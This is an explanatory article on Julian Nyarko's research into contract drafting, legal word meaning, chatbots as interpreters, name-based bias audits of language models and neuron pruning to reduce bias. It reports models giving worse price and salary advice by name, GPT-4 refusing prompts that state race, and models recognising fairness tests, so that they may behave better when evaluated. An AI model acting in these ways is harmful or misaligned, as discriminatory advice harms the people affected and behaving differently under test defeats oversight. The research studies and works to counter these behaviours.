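# Julian Nyarko's research on contracts, legal language and bias in language models

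## Contracts and legal words as data

Julian Nyarko is a law professor at Stanford University who uses statistics and computing to study contracts, legal language and discrimination. He studied law at the University of Hamburg until 2011, then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, for a master's degree and a doctorate in jurisprudence and social policy, and taught himself to program along the way. According to his curriculum vitae (Nyarko, 2025), he then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Columbia Law School, joined Stanford as an assistant professor in 2019 and became a full professor in 2024. His faculty page, Stanford Law School's *Julian Nyarko*, lists him as co-chair of the school's AI initiative and senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI.

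Nyarko directs liftlab (Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab), with Megan Ma as executive director. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025) announced the lab on September 15. The lab tests and builds AI tools for private legal practice. Its founding advisors include the legal technology company Harvey and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, which both have a stake in its findings.

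A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Nyarko's later studies test these models directly, for example by checking whether their advice changes with a person's name. He is also one of many contributors to LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks for models. His earlier work used simpler tools. A lawyer usually reads one contract closely to find out what it requires. Treating contracts as data means having a computer check the same feature in hundreds of thousands of them, then looking for factors that predict the result.

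### A missing clause in half a million contracts

Economic theories of contract often assume that sophisticated parties write terms that maximize their joint gain. According to a review on Jotwell, a site that discusses new legal scholarship, some scholars have built a whole theory of contract law on that assumption. On this view, if two large companies leave out a clause, they have a reason for doing so.

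Nyarko (2021), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, tested the assumption on the forum selection clause, which sets in advance whether a dispute will go to a particular court or a private arbitrator. The clause is short, and law students learn about it in their first year. Leaving it out can be expensive. When the phone company Sprint announced a merger with its competitor Nextel in 2004, regional partners whose contracts lacked the clause filed parallel suits in Delaware and Illinois to block the merger. Sprint ended the litigation by buying eight of its ten partners.

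The contracts come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to file every agreement that is material to their business and outside its ordinary course. In the article's draft, Nyarko (2019) collected 780,689 agreements from 2000 to 2016 and, after dropping duplicates and amendments, kept 507,852 from 18,641 companies. He labelled 48,949 randomly drawn paragraphs by hand, trained a classifier on four fifths of them to identify court clauses, and tested it on the rest. It classified 99.88 percent correctly, but almost any classifier would score well on this measure because most paragraphs contain no court clause. It is more informative that 89 percent of the paragraphs it flagged were court clauses, and that it found 94 percent of all the court clauses. According to Stanford Law School's *A Passion for Data, a Vision for Law*, Nyarko and Peter Adelson have since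 released the Material Contracts Corpus, a larger public collection of over a million contracts filed up to 2023.

Only 44 percent of the contracts had a forum clause, while 75 percent had a clause choosing which state's or country's law applies. The gap is odd because both clauses address the same kind of legal uncertainty. Companies also didn't seem to have a policy, since most chose a court in some contracts and not in others.

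This pattern could still reflect deliberate choices, since deals differ. Nyarko therefore compared pairs of contracts that had the same parties and, in the stricter versions, the same type, format and industry. When the same law firm had drafted both contracts, they differed on the clause in 13 to 23 percent of pairs, depending on the statistical model. A change of law firm added 15 to 23 percentage points, roughly doubling the rate. A change of general counsel, the company's own chief lawyer, added at most six points and usually had no detectable effect.

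Nyarko also tested whether companies pick a law firm because they like the way it drafts. Several firms collapsed during the period, so their clients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to drafting. When these clients changed firms, the clause still tended to change. He also followed 49 lawyers from the collapsed firms to their new ones. Those who changed their practice on the clause kept their clients about as often as those who did not.

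Nyarko next tested whether the presence of a forum clause reflects bargaining or copying. For contracts between two law firms, he compared the first tenth of the text with contracts that each firm had drafted without the other in the previous year. If one firm had a near-identical earlier contract and the other had nothing similar, he inferred that the first had supplied the draft. The final contract had a forum clause 87 percent of the time when that firm's template included one, and 15 percent of the time when it did not. The other firm's usual practice made no measurable difference, so lawyers who routinely included the clause in their own contracts apparently accepted its absence when another firm wrote the draft.

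Changes in the law did not shift the habit either. Starting in June 2011, the Supreme Court narrowed the range of states where a plaintiff can sue a company, and in December 2013 it told federal courts to enforce forum clauses in all but exceptional cases. Both changes made the clause more useful, but its frequency stayed within the range Nyarko forecast from the earlier trend. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the rulings that narrowed jurisdiction were not contract cases. Use of the clause was also already rising, so a modest reaction could fall within the forecast's margin of error.

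A sticky term is a clause that drafters carry over from earlier documents even when a better one is available. Here, they carried over the omission of a clause. If that is common, two assumptions that contract scholars often make look unreliable. The first is that default rules, which apply when a contract is silent, matter little between big companies because the companies will replace a bad default with their own terms. The second is that a term is efficient if many contracts contain it.

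The lawyers Nyarko interviewed saw no hidden advantage in omitting a forum clause. They expected virtually every material contract to have one, and one senior partner called leaving the forum open "borderline malpractice". Even lawyers who often omitted the clause said much the same. Nyarko leans towards inattention as the explanation, but he cannot rule out that lawyers notice the gap and have too little incentive to fix it.

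The forum study covers one clause and is observational. Nyarko also cites American Bar Association figures showing that lawyers do fight over some other terms, and that the stronger side gets more of what it wants. In company acquisitions, a provision that spares the seller from paying for consequential losses appears about half the time when the buyer's market value is less than ten times the price, but only a fifth of the time when it is more than 200 times the price. The forum study refutes the claim that parties optimize every term in an expensive contract, but it is consistent with a narrower theory that they optimize the terms they bother to negotiate.

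Contract terms do eventually change. In *Contractual Evolution*, Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley (2022) theorize that this happens as lawyers learn from one deal to the next and adapt terms to new laws, court rulings and economic shocks. The article's subjects include COVID-19 and the #MeToo movement.

### Do judges and laypeople mean the same thing by "reasonable"?

Once a dispute reaches court, the question is usually what the words mean. US courts often apply a text's ordinary meaning, the meaning it would have for an ordinary speaker of the language. People have long suspected that judges, who are not ordinary speakers, read their own understanding into words like "reasonable". Nyarko and Sanga (2021) made this suspicion testable in *A Statistical Test for Legal Interpretation*. They treat judges and laypeople as speakers of two languages whose words are spelled the same, and ask whether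 "reasonable" in one is a good translation of "reasonable" in the other.

The first step is to represent word usage as numbers. A small neural network learns from a group's texts to predict which words appear near each word. In the process, it assigns every word a vector, which in this study is a list of 100 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Nyarko and Sanga trained one network on judicial opinions and another on the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large sample of general writing and speech.

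The two sets of vectors are not yet comparable. Each network has its own arbitrary coordinates, like two maps of one city with north pointing in different directions. So the second step rotates one set until the words common to both corpora line up as well as possible, leaving out the word under test. If J and L are the judges' and laypeople's vectors for that word, the difference in use is

d = 1 − (J · L) / (|J| |L|)

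The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A d of 0 means both groups use the word the same way, and a d of 1 means the two uses are unrelated.

The measure d can be positive even when two groups agree on a word's meaning. Judges might write mostly about reasonable conduct and journalists about reasonable prices, while agreeing on what "reasonable" means. Nyarko and Sanga therefore split the measure into three parts, d = γ + π + u, where γ is the difference in meaning, π covers topic, style and grammar, and u is chance. To account for u, they draw random samples of sentences from each corpus, retrain both networks, and average d over 30 rounds. To account for π, they need control words for which γ is zero. They use words for quantities, such as "seven", "half" and "miles", because linguists have found the meanings of number words unusually stable across languages. The spread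 of d among these control words shows how much d can vary when two groups agree on meaning. The p-value is the share of control words whose d is at least as large as that of the tested word.

The p-value was 0.01 for "reasonable" and 0.07 for "consent". This implies that, of the 82 control words frequent enough to use, about one was as far apart as "reasonable" and about six were as far apart as "consent". The test can detect a difference but can't show what it is, so Nyarko and Sanga looked up the nearest neighbours of "reasonable" in each set of vectors. These were "rational", "justifiable" and "realistic" for judges, and "valid", "prudent" and "sensible" for laypeople. They read the judges' list as slightly more tolerant of conduct that falls short of the ideal, but they call this kind of reading subjective.

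The strength of the result depends on the control words. As a check, Nyarko and Sanga measured 22 terms from the federal rules of civil procedure, such as "action" and "discovery", which have special meanings in court. These terms had an average difference of 0.46, against 0.24 for the quantity words used as controls, as one would expect if the test works. But all the remaining words averaged 0.36, still well above the controls. Either judges and laypeople disagree about the meaning of many English words, or quantity words appear in more uniform contexts than other words do, in which case the test finds disagreement too easily. Nyarko and Sanga acknowledge this risk and say they cannot check the assumption within their framework. It seems safest to treat the finding on "reasonable" as strong evidence that judges and laypeople use the word differently, and weaker evidence that they understand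 it differently.

A variant of the test measures whether one group uses two phrases in the same way. Commercial contracts oblige parties to use their "best efforts", "reasonable best efforts" or "good faith efforts", and a committee of the American Bar Association ranks "best efforts" as the strictest and "good faith efforts" as the most lenient. In about 500,000 contracts, Nyarko and Sanga found no significant difference between best and reasonable best efforts (p = 0.94) or between best and good faith efforts (p = 0.69). Delaware's courts also generally refuse to distinguish the phrases. Nyarko and Sanga describe the phrases as equivalent in their conclusion, although a high p-value does not prove equivalence. The forum study suggests another possible reason for the result, which is that lawyers may inherit "best efforts" from a template without choosing it, so the text around it would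 not reflect a deliberate choice.

### Asking a chatbot what a text means

Asking a language model has been a much quicker option since 2023. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the case for using models to interpret contracts, which they call "generative interpretation". They see models as the future "workhorse of contractual interpretation" (quoted in Penn Today), able to find ordinary meaning in context, measure ambiguity and fill gaps. A prompt also costs almost nothing compared with surveys and expert witnesses. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model need not be perfect, only harder to misuse than the alternatives, since judges can already choose the dictionary definition that suits them.

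In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The question in the case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, was whether a policy covering a contractor's "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. In a separate opinion, Newsom reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use language because they are trained on text ranging from novels to comment threads. Later that year he did the same with "physically restrained", in a case about a robber who threatened someone with a gun.

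In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) object to treating a chatbot's claims about ordinary language as evidence because it was trained on such language. They argue that developers do not optimize chatbots to make correct claims of this kind, and that a chatbot cannot reliably summarize the text it learned from. They also showed that very small changes to a prompt, which a judge might make without noticing, could reverse the answer. They would still let judges use a model to test their reasoning against arguments they have overlooked.

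That demonstration covered only two disputes. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) then ran a much larger test in *Prompting from the bench*, which appeared at a computing conference in June 2026. They took 138 short insurance scenarios that 1,338 American native speakers of English had already judged. In one, a minor accident damages the GPS unit in Steve's car, and the policy covers "accessories". They put each scenario, in nine wordings, to 14 openly available models and GPT-4. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or reversed the order of two options. Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed that he was covered. A reader with a settled view gives the same verdict however the question is worded.

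Slight changes of format often led the models to very different conclusions, and the pattern varied across model families and sizes. Agreement with the human respondents was moderate at best, and some models reached that level only with certain wordings. In an earlier study that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, the law professor Jonathan Choi wrote 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions that Arbel and Hoffman had used, and also found considerable sensitivity to phrasing.

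This is good evidence against relying on a single prompt to a model of that generation, but it is less decisive about the practice in general. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the experiment measured the probability of an immediate "yes" or "no", so the model could not reason first. The experiment also did not measure how well judges with dictionaries would have predicted the answers of the same 1,338 people, so Arbel and Hoffman's comparison remains open. Still, anyone who presents a model's answer to a court ought to show that it holds when the prompt is reworded. Newsom wrote his two opinions before anyone had tested that on a large scale.

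Nyarko and Sanga's method, like a chatbot, relies on a neural network trained on text, but the two measure different things. The statistical test measures how people use a word when they are writing about something else. A chatbot's answer to a question about meaning probably draws on what people *say* about words, in dictionaries and online arguments, as Purushothama and colleagues suggest. The test also includes a benchmark for chance, which a chatbot's reply lacks on its own. However, the test compares groups of speakers and does not apply a word to facts, so it cannot determine whether a trampoline is landscaping.

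Nyarko does not appear to have taken a side in this dispute in print. His curriculum vitae, which lists publications up to September 2025, has no title on chatbots as interpreters of ordinary meaning. Brandon Waldon, one of the critics, wrote a 2023 paper with Nyarko and Ma, but it was about how experts label data.

### Letting a model write the contract

In a 2026 interview, Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Nyarko described testing Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, on legal drafting. He and his colleagues gave it a term sheet, a short summary of what the parties to an investment have agreed, and asked for the full legal documents. The results looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contracts but does not specialize in venture financing. A colleague who does specialize in it called the company charter "total, total trash".

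They then added the model documents of the National Venture Capital Association, detailed standard forms that require the drafter to make many choices, and gave the model a structure to follow. After about a week of adjustments, the model produced a set of five agreements that this colleague and several other specialists generally rated as high in quality. Nyarko calls the exercise anecdotal, not a rigorous study, and he gave no scores or error counts. The second attempt used both the forms and a week of adjustments, so it is unclear from the trial how much each contributed.

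The drafts improved partly because of a template. That makes sense, because standard forms contain years of specialists' decisions that a term sheet leaves out. But templates also bring back the problem from the forum study. A model that follows a standard form closely will reproduce its gaps, and faster than a law firm can, so someone still has to know which clauses to check.

Another liftlab project, the Contractual Drafting Risk Assessment tool, tries to gather that knowledge by using thousands of court opinions on contract interpretation to find wording that has led to disputes. Nyarko imagines a warning light that comes on as a lawyer types a risky phrase. A phrase may appear often in court simply because it appears often in contracts, so the lab also needs to know how common it is in agreements that never caused trouble. A collection like the Material Contracts Corpus could supply that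 figure. Settlements are harder to account for, because many disputes end before a judge writes an opinion. Nyarko says contract scholars would really like to follow every contract to its end, including those whose disputes settled, and to know what issues the parties raised.

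## Does a chatbot's advice change with a person's name?

An audit study changes one signal, such as a name, keeps all else the same and compares the outcomes. In the civil rights era, researchers sent pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike except for their race, and recorded whether both got the same offer of a house or a job. In the best-known version, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and varied the applicant's name. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

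Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) ran this kind of experiment on language models in *What's in a Name?*, first released in February 2024 and revised in January 2025. They used names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race, or gave a reply that ignored the rest of the prompt. Names are also harder to keep out of a commercial product, because a company can withhold its customers' race from a chatbot but may want the chatbot to address them by name.

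### How the experiment worked

The study uses five scenarios, each designed to test for a different stereotype. A user asks what to offer for something a named person is selling (wealth), how likely that person is to win a chess match (intellect) or an election (popularity), where a young athlete will rank (athleticism), or what salary to offer a job candidate (employability). Most scenarios have several variations, such as whether the item for sale is a bicycle, a car or a house, for a total of 14.

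Each variation has three levels of context. The low level gives almost nothing beyond the name. The high level adds a description, such as a car's make and year. The numeric level also adds a numeric anchor, a figure the model can base its answer on directly, such as the car's market price. That makes 42 prompt templates, which are fixed requests with a blank for the name.

Salinas and colleagues filled the blank with 40 names, ten each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They chose first names that Americans in an earlier survey had most reliably linked to one race. Every Black-sounding first name got the surname Washington and every white-sounding one got Becker. They sent each combination of prompt and name 100 times to GPT-4, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and collected 168,000 responses (42 prompts × 40 names × 100 repeats). They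 also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, PaLM-2, Llama-3 70B and Mistral Large.

All the prompts asked for a number. Many earlier audits had asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hire someone, and Salinas and colleagues suspected that such questions were too coarse to detect a small bias.

### What GPT-4 advised

The purchase scenario shows the effect of context most clearly. These are the average opening offers that GPT-4 suggested to the buyer:

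| Item | Context | Black-sounding seller | White-sounding seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Low | $74 | $154 |
| Bicycle | High: 2021 Trek Verve 3 Disc | $338 | $342 |
| Bicycle | Numeric: listed value of $500 | $394 | $394 |
| Car | Low | $16,410 | $18,718 |
| Car | High: 2015 Honda Accord | $8,175 | $8,199 |
| Car | Numeric: listed value of $15,000 | $12,315 | $12,461 |
| House | Low | $351,640 | $348,488 |
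| House | High: size, age, city | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| House | Numeric: listed price of $500,000 | $449,412 | $449,675 |

When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering twice as much to sellers with white-sounding names as to sellers with Black-sounding names. Most of that gap comes from the high offers to white men. The average offer was $226 for white men, $86 for Black men, $81 for white women and $61 for Black women, so the racial gap was $140 among men and $20 among women. Low offers hurt the seller, though the buyer who gets the advice may well welcome them.

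For the house, by contrast, adding detail widened the racial gap. Without details, the gap was within the margin of error. When the prompt described a three-bedroom house in Austin, Texas, GPT-4's suggestions were about $27,000 lower for a seller with a Black-sounding name. Some responses included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. The prompt named the city but not the neighbourhood, so the extra detail let the model apply a stereotype about where the seller lived.

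Averaged over every scenario except sports, Black women fared worst by far. In basketball, the bias favoured Black athletes, as Salinas and colleagues had expected. Given a description of a skilled player, GPT-4 ranked Black-sounding names around 16th out of 100 and white-sounding names around 22nd. Stereotypes didn't predict the lacrosse results, though. The sport has historically had few Black players, yet GPT-4 ranked Black-sounding names level with white-sounding ones or slightly above.

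The results in the study's tables are more mixed than its abstract suggests, which describes the biases as "consistent across 42 prompt templates". In chess, men got better odds than women when the prompt described their skills, but Black players did no worse than white ones. GPT-4 suggested a salary about $1,300 higher for software developers with Black-sounding names when the prompt gave no details. For lawyers with three years of experience, it suggested $2,100 less for Black-sounding names and $5,200 less for women. The average pattern is real, but a company could not use it to predict the result for its own product.

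### Why a number in the prompt helps

Numeric anchors removed the gaps almost entirely in most scenarios. The likely reason is that they came close to supplying the answer. In chess, the prompt gave the named player a rating of 1800 and the opponent 1600. The standard rating formula turns that difference into an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

and 0.76 was GPT-4's average answer for every group. In sports, the prompt mentioned that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, and GPT-4 answered 45th every time.

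In the city council scenario, adding a number to the prompt introduced a gap. With no details, or with only a résumé, GPT-4 gave candidates with Black-sounding and white-sounding names the same 43 percent chance of winning. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the chances became 45 percent for Black-sounding names and 52 percent for white-sounding ones. A campaign budget doesn't translate into a chance of winning the way a listed price translates into an offer, so GPT-4 still had to estimate the money's effect. GPT-4o showed no such gap.

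A company can therefore reduce this kind of bias by giving the model a relevant figure, if a good one exists. It also has to check where the figure comes from. In the hiring scenario, the figure was the candidate's previous salary, and GPT-4 then offered nearly the same amount whatever the name. If an earlier employer had underpaid the candidate because of race or sex, the new offer would carry the underpayment forward.

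### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which disproportionately excluded Black employees, and it failed to show that a diploma was relevant to the job. The Court therefore held that the requirement was illegal regardless of the company's intent.

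Salinas and colleagues do not claim to have found disparate treatment. It is hard to say what intent would mean for a language model, and they varied names, not race itself. But the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes have argued that employment law should protect people whom others regard as Black because of their names, whatever their actual race.

*What's in a Name?* claims that the gaps are evidence of adverse impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group. A finding of disparate impact would also require a judgement that the gap is unjustified. The disparate impact doctrine applies only where a statute provides for it, as in employment, credit and housing, so it would not obviously cover a private bicycle sale.

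Some people might defend a difference in advice like the one in Salinas and colleagues' hypothetical example, where a financial chatbot gives more cautious investment advice to users with Black-sounding names. These users have less money on average, and cautious advice generally suits people with less money, so the advice might leave them better off as a group. In a Stanford Law School interview about the study, *SLS's Julian Nyarko on Why Large Language Models...*, Nyarko says a company should use names this way only if it has consciously decided to.

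Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) argue in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about their own preferences is discrimination even when the average is accurate. Their argument is a good reply to the example, in which the chatbot could simply ask users how much money they have.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed all agencies to make its enforcement a low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In December, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organizations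 that receive federal money. Several other departments, including the Department of Education (2026), did the same in 2026.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The opinion does not change the law. The human resources association SHRM points out that private plaintiffs can still sue and that Supreme Court precedent still binds the courts. Claims under state law also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An audit like Nyarko's is now more likely to matter in a private or state case than in a federal investigation.

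### How much the study can show

A name can signal social class as well as race, and the study cannot separate their effects. Nyarko's explanation in the Stanford interview is partly about class. He suggests that if Black sellers get less for similar cars on sites like Craigslist, for instance because they more often live in poorer areas, a model trained on those posts will reproduce the lower prices. That is plausible, but he could not check it because the developers of models like GPT-4 do not release their training data.

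The surnames raise a similar problem. Every Black-sounding name ended in Washington and every white-sounding one in Becker, so some of the racial gap could come from those two surnames in particular. Salinas and colleagues avoided other surnames because people link them less reliably to one race. The comparisons between men and women do not have this problem, since both sexes shared the same surnames.

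The prompts also told the model to reply only with a number and to guess if it lacked information. Without those instructions, a chatbot asked what to pay for an unspecified bicycle would be more likely to ask a question or give a range. The low-context results show what a model associates with a name when it has little other information, and they probably overstate the gap that a buyer with a particular bicycle in mind would see.

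Then there is the question of sample size. Each racial group has 2,000 responses per template, but only 20 names. If k is the number of names, m the number of repeats, τ² the variance between names of the same group and σ² the variance between repeated answers for one name, the variance of the group's average is

τ²/k + σ²/(km)

More repeats shrink only the second term. With a million repeats, the study would still have 20 names per race, and a different 20 might give a somewhat different average. The confidence intervals in the study's tables pool all the responses in a group, so they probably understate how much the results could vary with other names.

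Salinas and colleagues partly address this by plotting the average result for each name. Outside sports, Black-sounding names did systematically worse, so a few odd names do not explain the overall pattern. The direction of the average gap is therefore fairly secure, but the exact dollar figures are less certain. Salary gaps of a few hundred dollars could easily change with a new set of names.

### Audits that found the opposite

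Other audits from the same period found gaps that favoured women and minorities. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. When the prompt stated the person's race and gender, the model favoured women and non-white people. When the prompt gave only a name, the effect was much smaller, and for Black-sounding names it was no longer statistically significant.

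In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the real files of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the names and pronouns and asked eight models to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Because the district is racially diverse, the researchers also repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with the name of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and found the same pattern.

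In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write over two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. Hispanic men often had the lowest acceptance rates, while Black women had above-average rates in three of the five models. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was under four percentage points in every model, and the order of the groups changed with the wording of the prompt.

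Some audits may find no gap because they use a coarse yes-or-no measure, but that can't explain a gap in the opposite direction. Tamkin and colleagues measured the exact probability of a "yes", and Gaebler and colleagues used a five-point scale. The choice of model doesn't explain it either, since Gaebler and colleagues and Nyarko's team both tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most obvious remaining difference is the task. Gaebler and colleagues also point to alignment, the last stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to give more desirable answers. Alignment suppresses openly discriminatory answers but may leave biases that are hard to predict.

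### What newer models do

In hiring decisions, the advantage for white and male names has mostly disappeared or reversed. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of otherwise identical candidate profiles with Black- and white-sounding names and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names or men, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or women, by up to 5.8.

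Some studies have found larger gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites a study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test in advance, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the study was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier study reported for charitable aid. It was not precise enough to rule out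 a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

Their study also shows a weakness of the method. When asked the purpose of a prompt that showed identical applications under different names, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. A model might behave better in such a test than in ordinary use, so Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some comparisons by also varying the quality of the applications. The models then rarely mentioned a fairness test, and there was still no detectable racial gap.

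Born and colleagues sent four models 80,000 requests for salary advice on behalf of job candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models suggested that men ask for higher salaries than women. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave as higher negotiating priorities for women, and stock options and relocation help as higher priorities for men.

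Gao and colleagues also tested three of these models in their hiring study. When screening résumés, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women, but all three suggested higher salaries for men when giving pay advice. The prompts differed in other ways, but this is strong evidence that the direction of a model's bias can change with the task. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that developers have trained models to be careful when judging applicants, while answers about pay draw on data from a world where men earn more.

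Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found a similar contrast when they stated a person's identity instead of using a name. Telling a model that it was a woman or a Hispanic person, for example, barely changed its score on a knowledge test. But when users described themselves that way and asked what salary to request, the suggested salary differed significantly in more than a quarter of the comparisons between groups.

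The gender gap that Nyarko's team found in salary figures therefore persists in a closely related task. It is unknown whether the racial gap in prices persists, because Born and colleagues used only white-sounding names and the hiring audits did not ask what to pay for a bicycle or a house. The closest recent evidence on race is a fill-in-the-blank test in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026). The six models tested, which run on a user's own computer, still tended to pick white names over others, although race mattered less than gender, age or how common the name was.

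These findings support the advice in *What's in a Name?* to audit a model when a company deploys it, on the task it will perform. Such a test takes little effort, but fixing the gaps it reveals is harder. Developers could train a model to avoid each gap as someone discovers it, which Nyarko compares to a game of Whac-a-Mole. In later work, he has tested whether the bias can be removed from inside the model instead.

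## Can racial bias be removed from inside a model?

The developer of a language model, the company that trains it, can't foresee every use that deployers, such as online shops or employers, will make of it. If the model stores racial bias as one general concept, the developer can remove it once and every deployer benefits, but if the bias takes a different form in each context, someone has to find and fix it in each one.

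In *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025), Nyarko and three co-authors tried to find out which is closer to the truth. They had some reason to expect the second answer, because racial disparities have different causes in different settings. For example, news coverage of crime may contribute to disparities in policing, while disparities in hiring depend partly on who hears about a job through friends.

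### Choosing which neurons to remove

The study uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta lets anyone download and alter. Like other language models, it contains layers of units called neurons. As the model reads a prompt, each neuron produces a number, called an activation, for each word, and weights determine how strongly that number affects the rest of the computation. Pruning means setting chosen parts of the model to zero so that they no longer affect its output.

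Ma and colleagues reused the purchase scenario from Nyarko's name audit, with 64 names instead of 40. They tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest racial gaps, including a car, a piano and a grill. For each product, they chose the neurons to prune in four steps:

1. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation a at each word t by its weight w and adding up the results: S = Σₜ aₜw. A high score means that the neuron contributes a lot to the output.
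2. They averaged each neuron's scores over the Black-associated names and over the white-associated names, and ranked the neurons once for each group.
3. They took the top 40 percent of the ranking for Black-associated names and dropped every neuron that was also in the top 35 percent for white-associated names.
4. They set the remaining neurons to zero.

If T_Black and T_white are the two top groups, the set of pruned neurons is

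P = T_Black \ T_white

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Suppose a model had only six neurons, and the cut-offs were the top three for Black-associated names and the top two for white-associated names:

| Neuron | Average score, Black-associated names | Average score, white-associated names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | Kept |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | Pruned |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Pruned |
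| 4 | 4 | 8 | Kept |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Kept |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Kept |

Here P = {1, 2, 3} \ {1, 4} = {2, 3}. Neuron 2 is the kind that Ma and colleagues wanted to find, since it matters much more for Black-associated names. Neuron 3 ranks third in both lists, and the rule prunes it only because the cut-off is looser for Black-associated names. In the real study, the rule would also prune a neuron that ranked 37 percent of the way down both lists. Even if the two rankings were identical, it would prune 5 percent of all neurons. Some of the pruned neurons, which Ma and colleagues call "biased", may therefore have little to do with race.

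The researchers also tried pruning attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on when processing a later one. They scored each head by its highest attention weight from any later word to the name. They then pruned the top 40 heads for Black-associated names, except those in the top five for white-associated names.

### How far the fix carried over

To compare products with very different prices, Ma and colleagues measured the racial gap as a standardized mean difference:

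SMD = (average for Black-associated names − average for white-associated names) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the answers. Before pruning, the gap averaged −0.59, so the model suggested offers about 0.6 standard deviations lower when the seller had a Black-associated name.

They then ran three tests on the ten purchase prompts. In the easiest, they pruned the parts they had identified with the same prompt. In the next, they pruned only the parts common to the other nine purchase prompts. In the hardest, they pruned the parts common to nine prompts about other subjects: three about services such as tax preparation, three about activities such as skiing, and three about finance, such as how much to save for school fees.

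| Where the pruned parts came from | Gap after pruning neurons | Gap after pruning attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same purchase prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts on other subjects | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons worked better than pruning attention heads in every test. It nearly closed the gap when the training and test prompts were the same, and cut it by about two thirds when the neurons were chosen using prompts about other purchases. When prompts about other subjects were used, pruning neurons cut the gap by 37 percent, while pruning attention heads made almost no difference.

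Ma and colleagues describe the 37 percent figure as a reduction of about 40 percent when pruning learned on financial decisions is applied to commercial transactions. But they selected the neurons to prune using all nine prompts together, only three of which were about finance, and they give no result for finance alone.

The measured side effects were small. At least 98 percent of the pruned models' answers were still numbers within the range of the original model's answers. This check would detect a model that started offering millions of dollars for a car, but not one that had become worse at arithmetic or at answering history questions.

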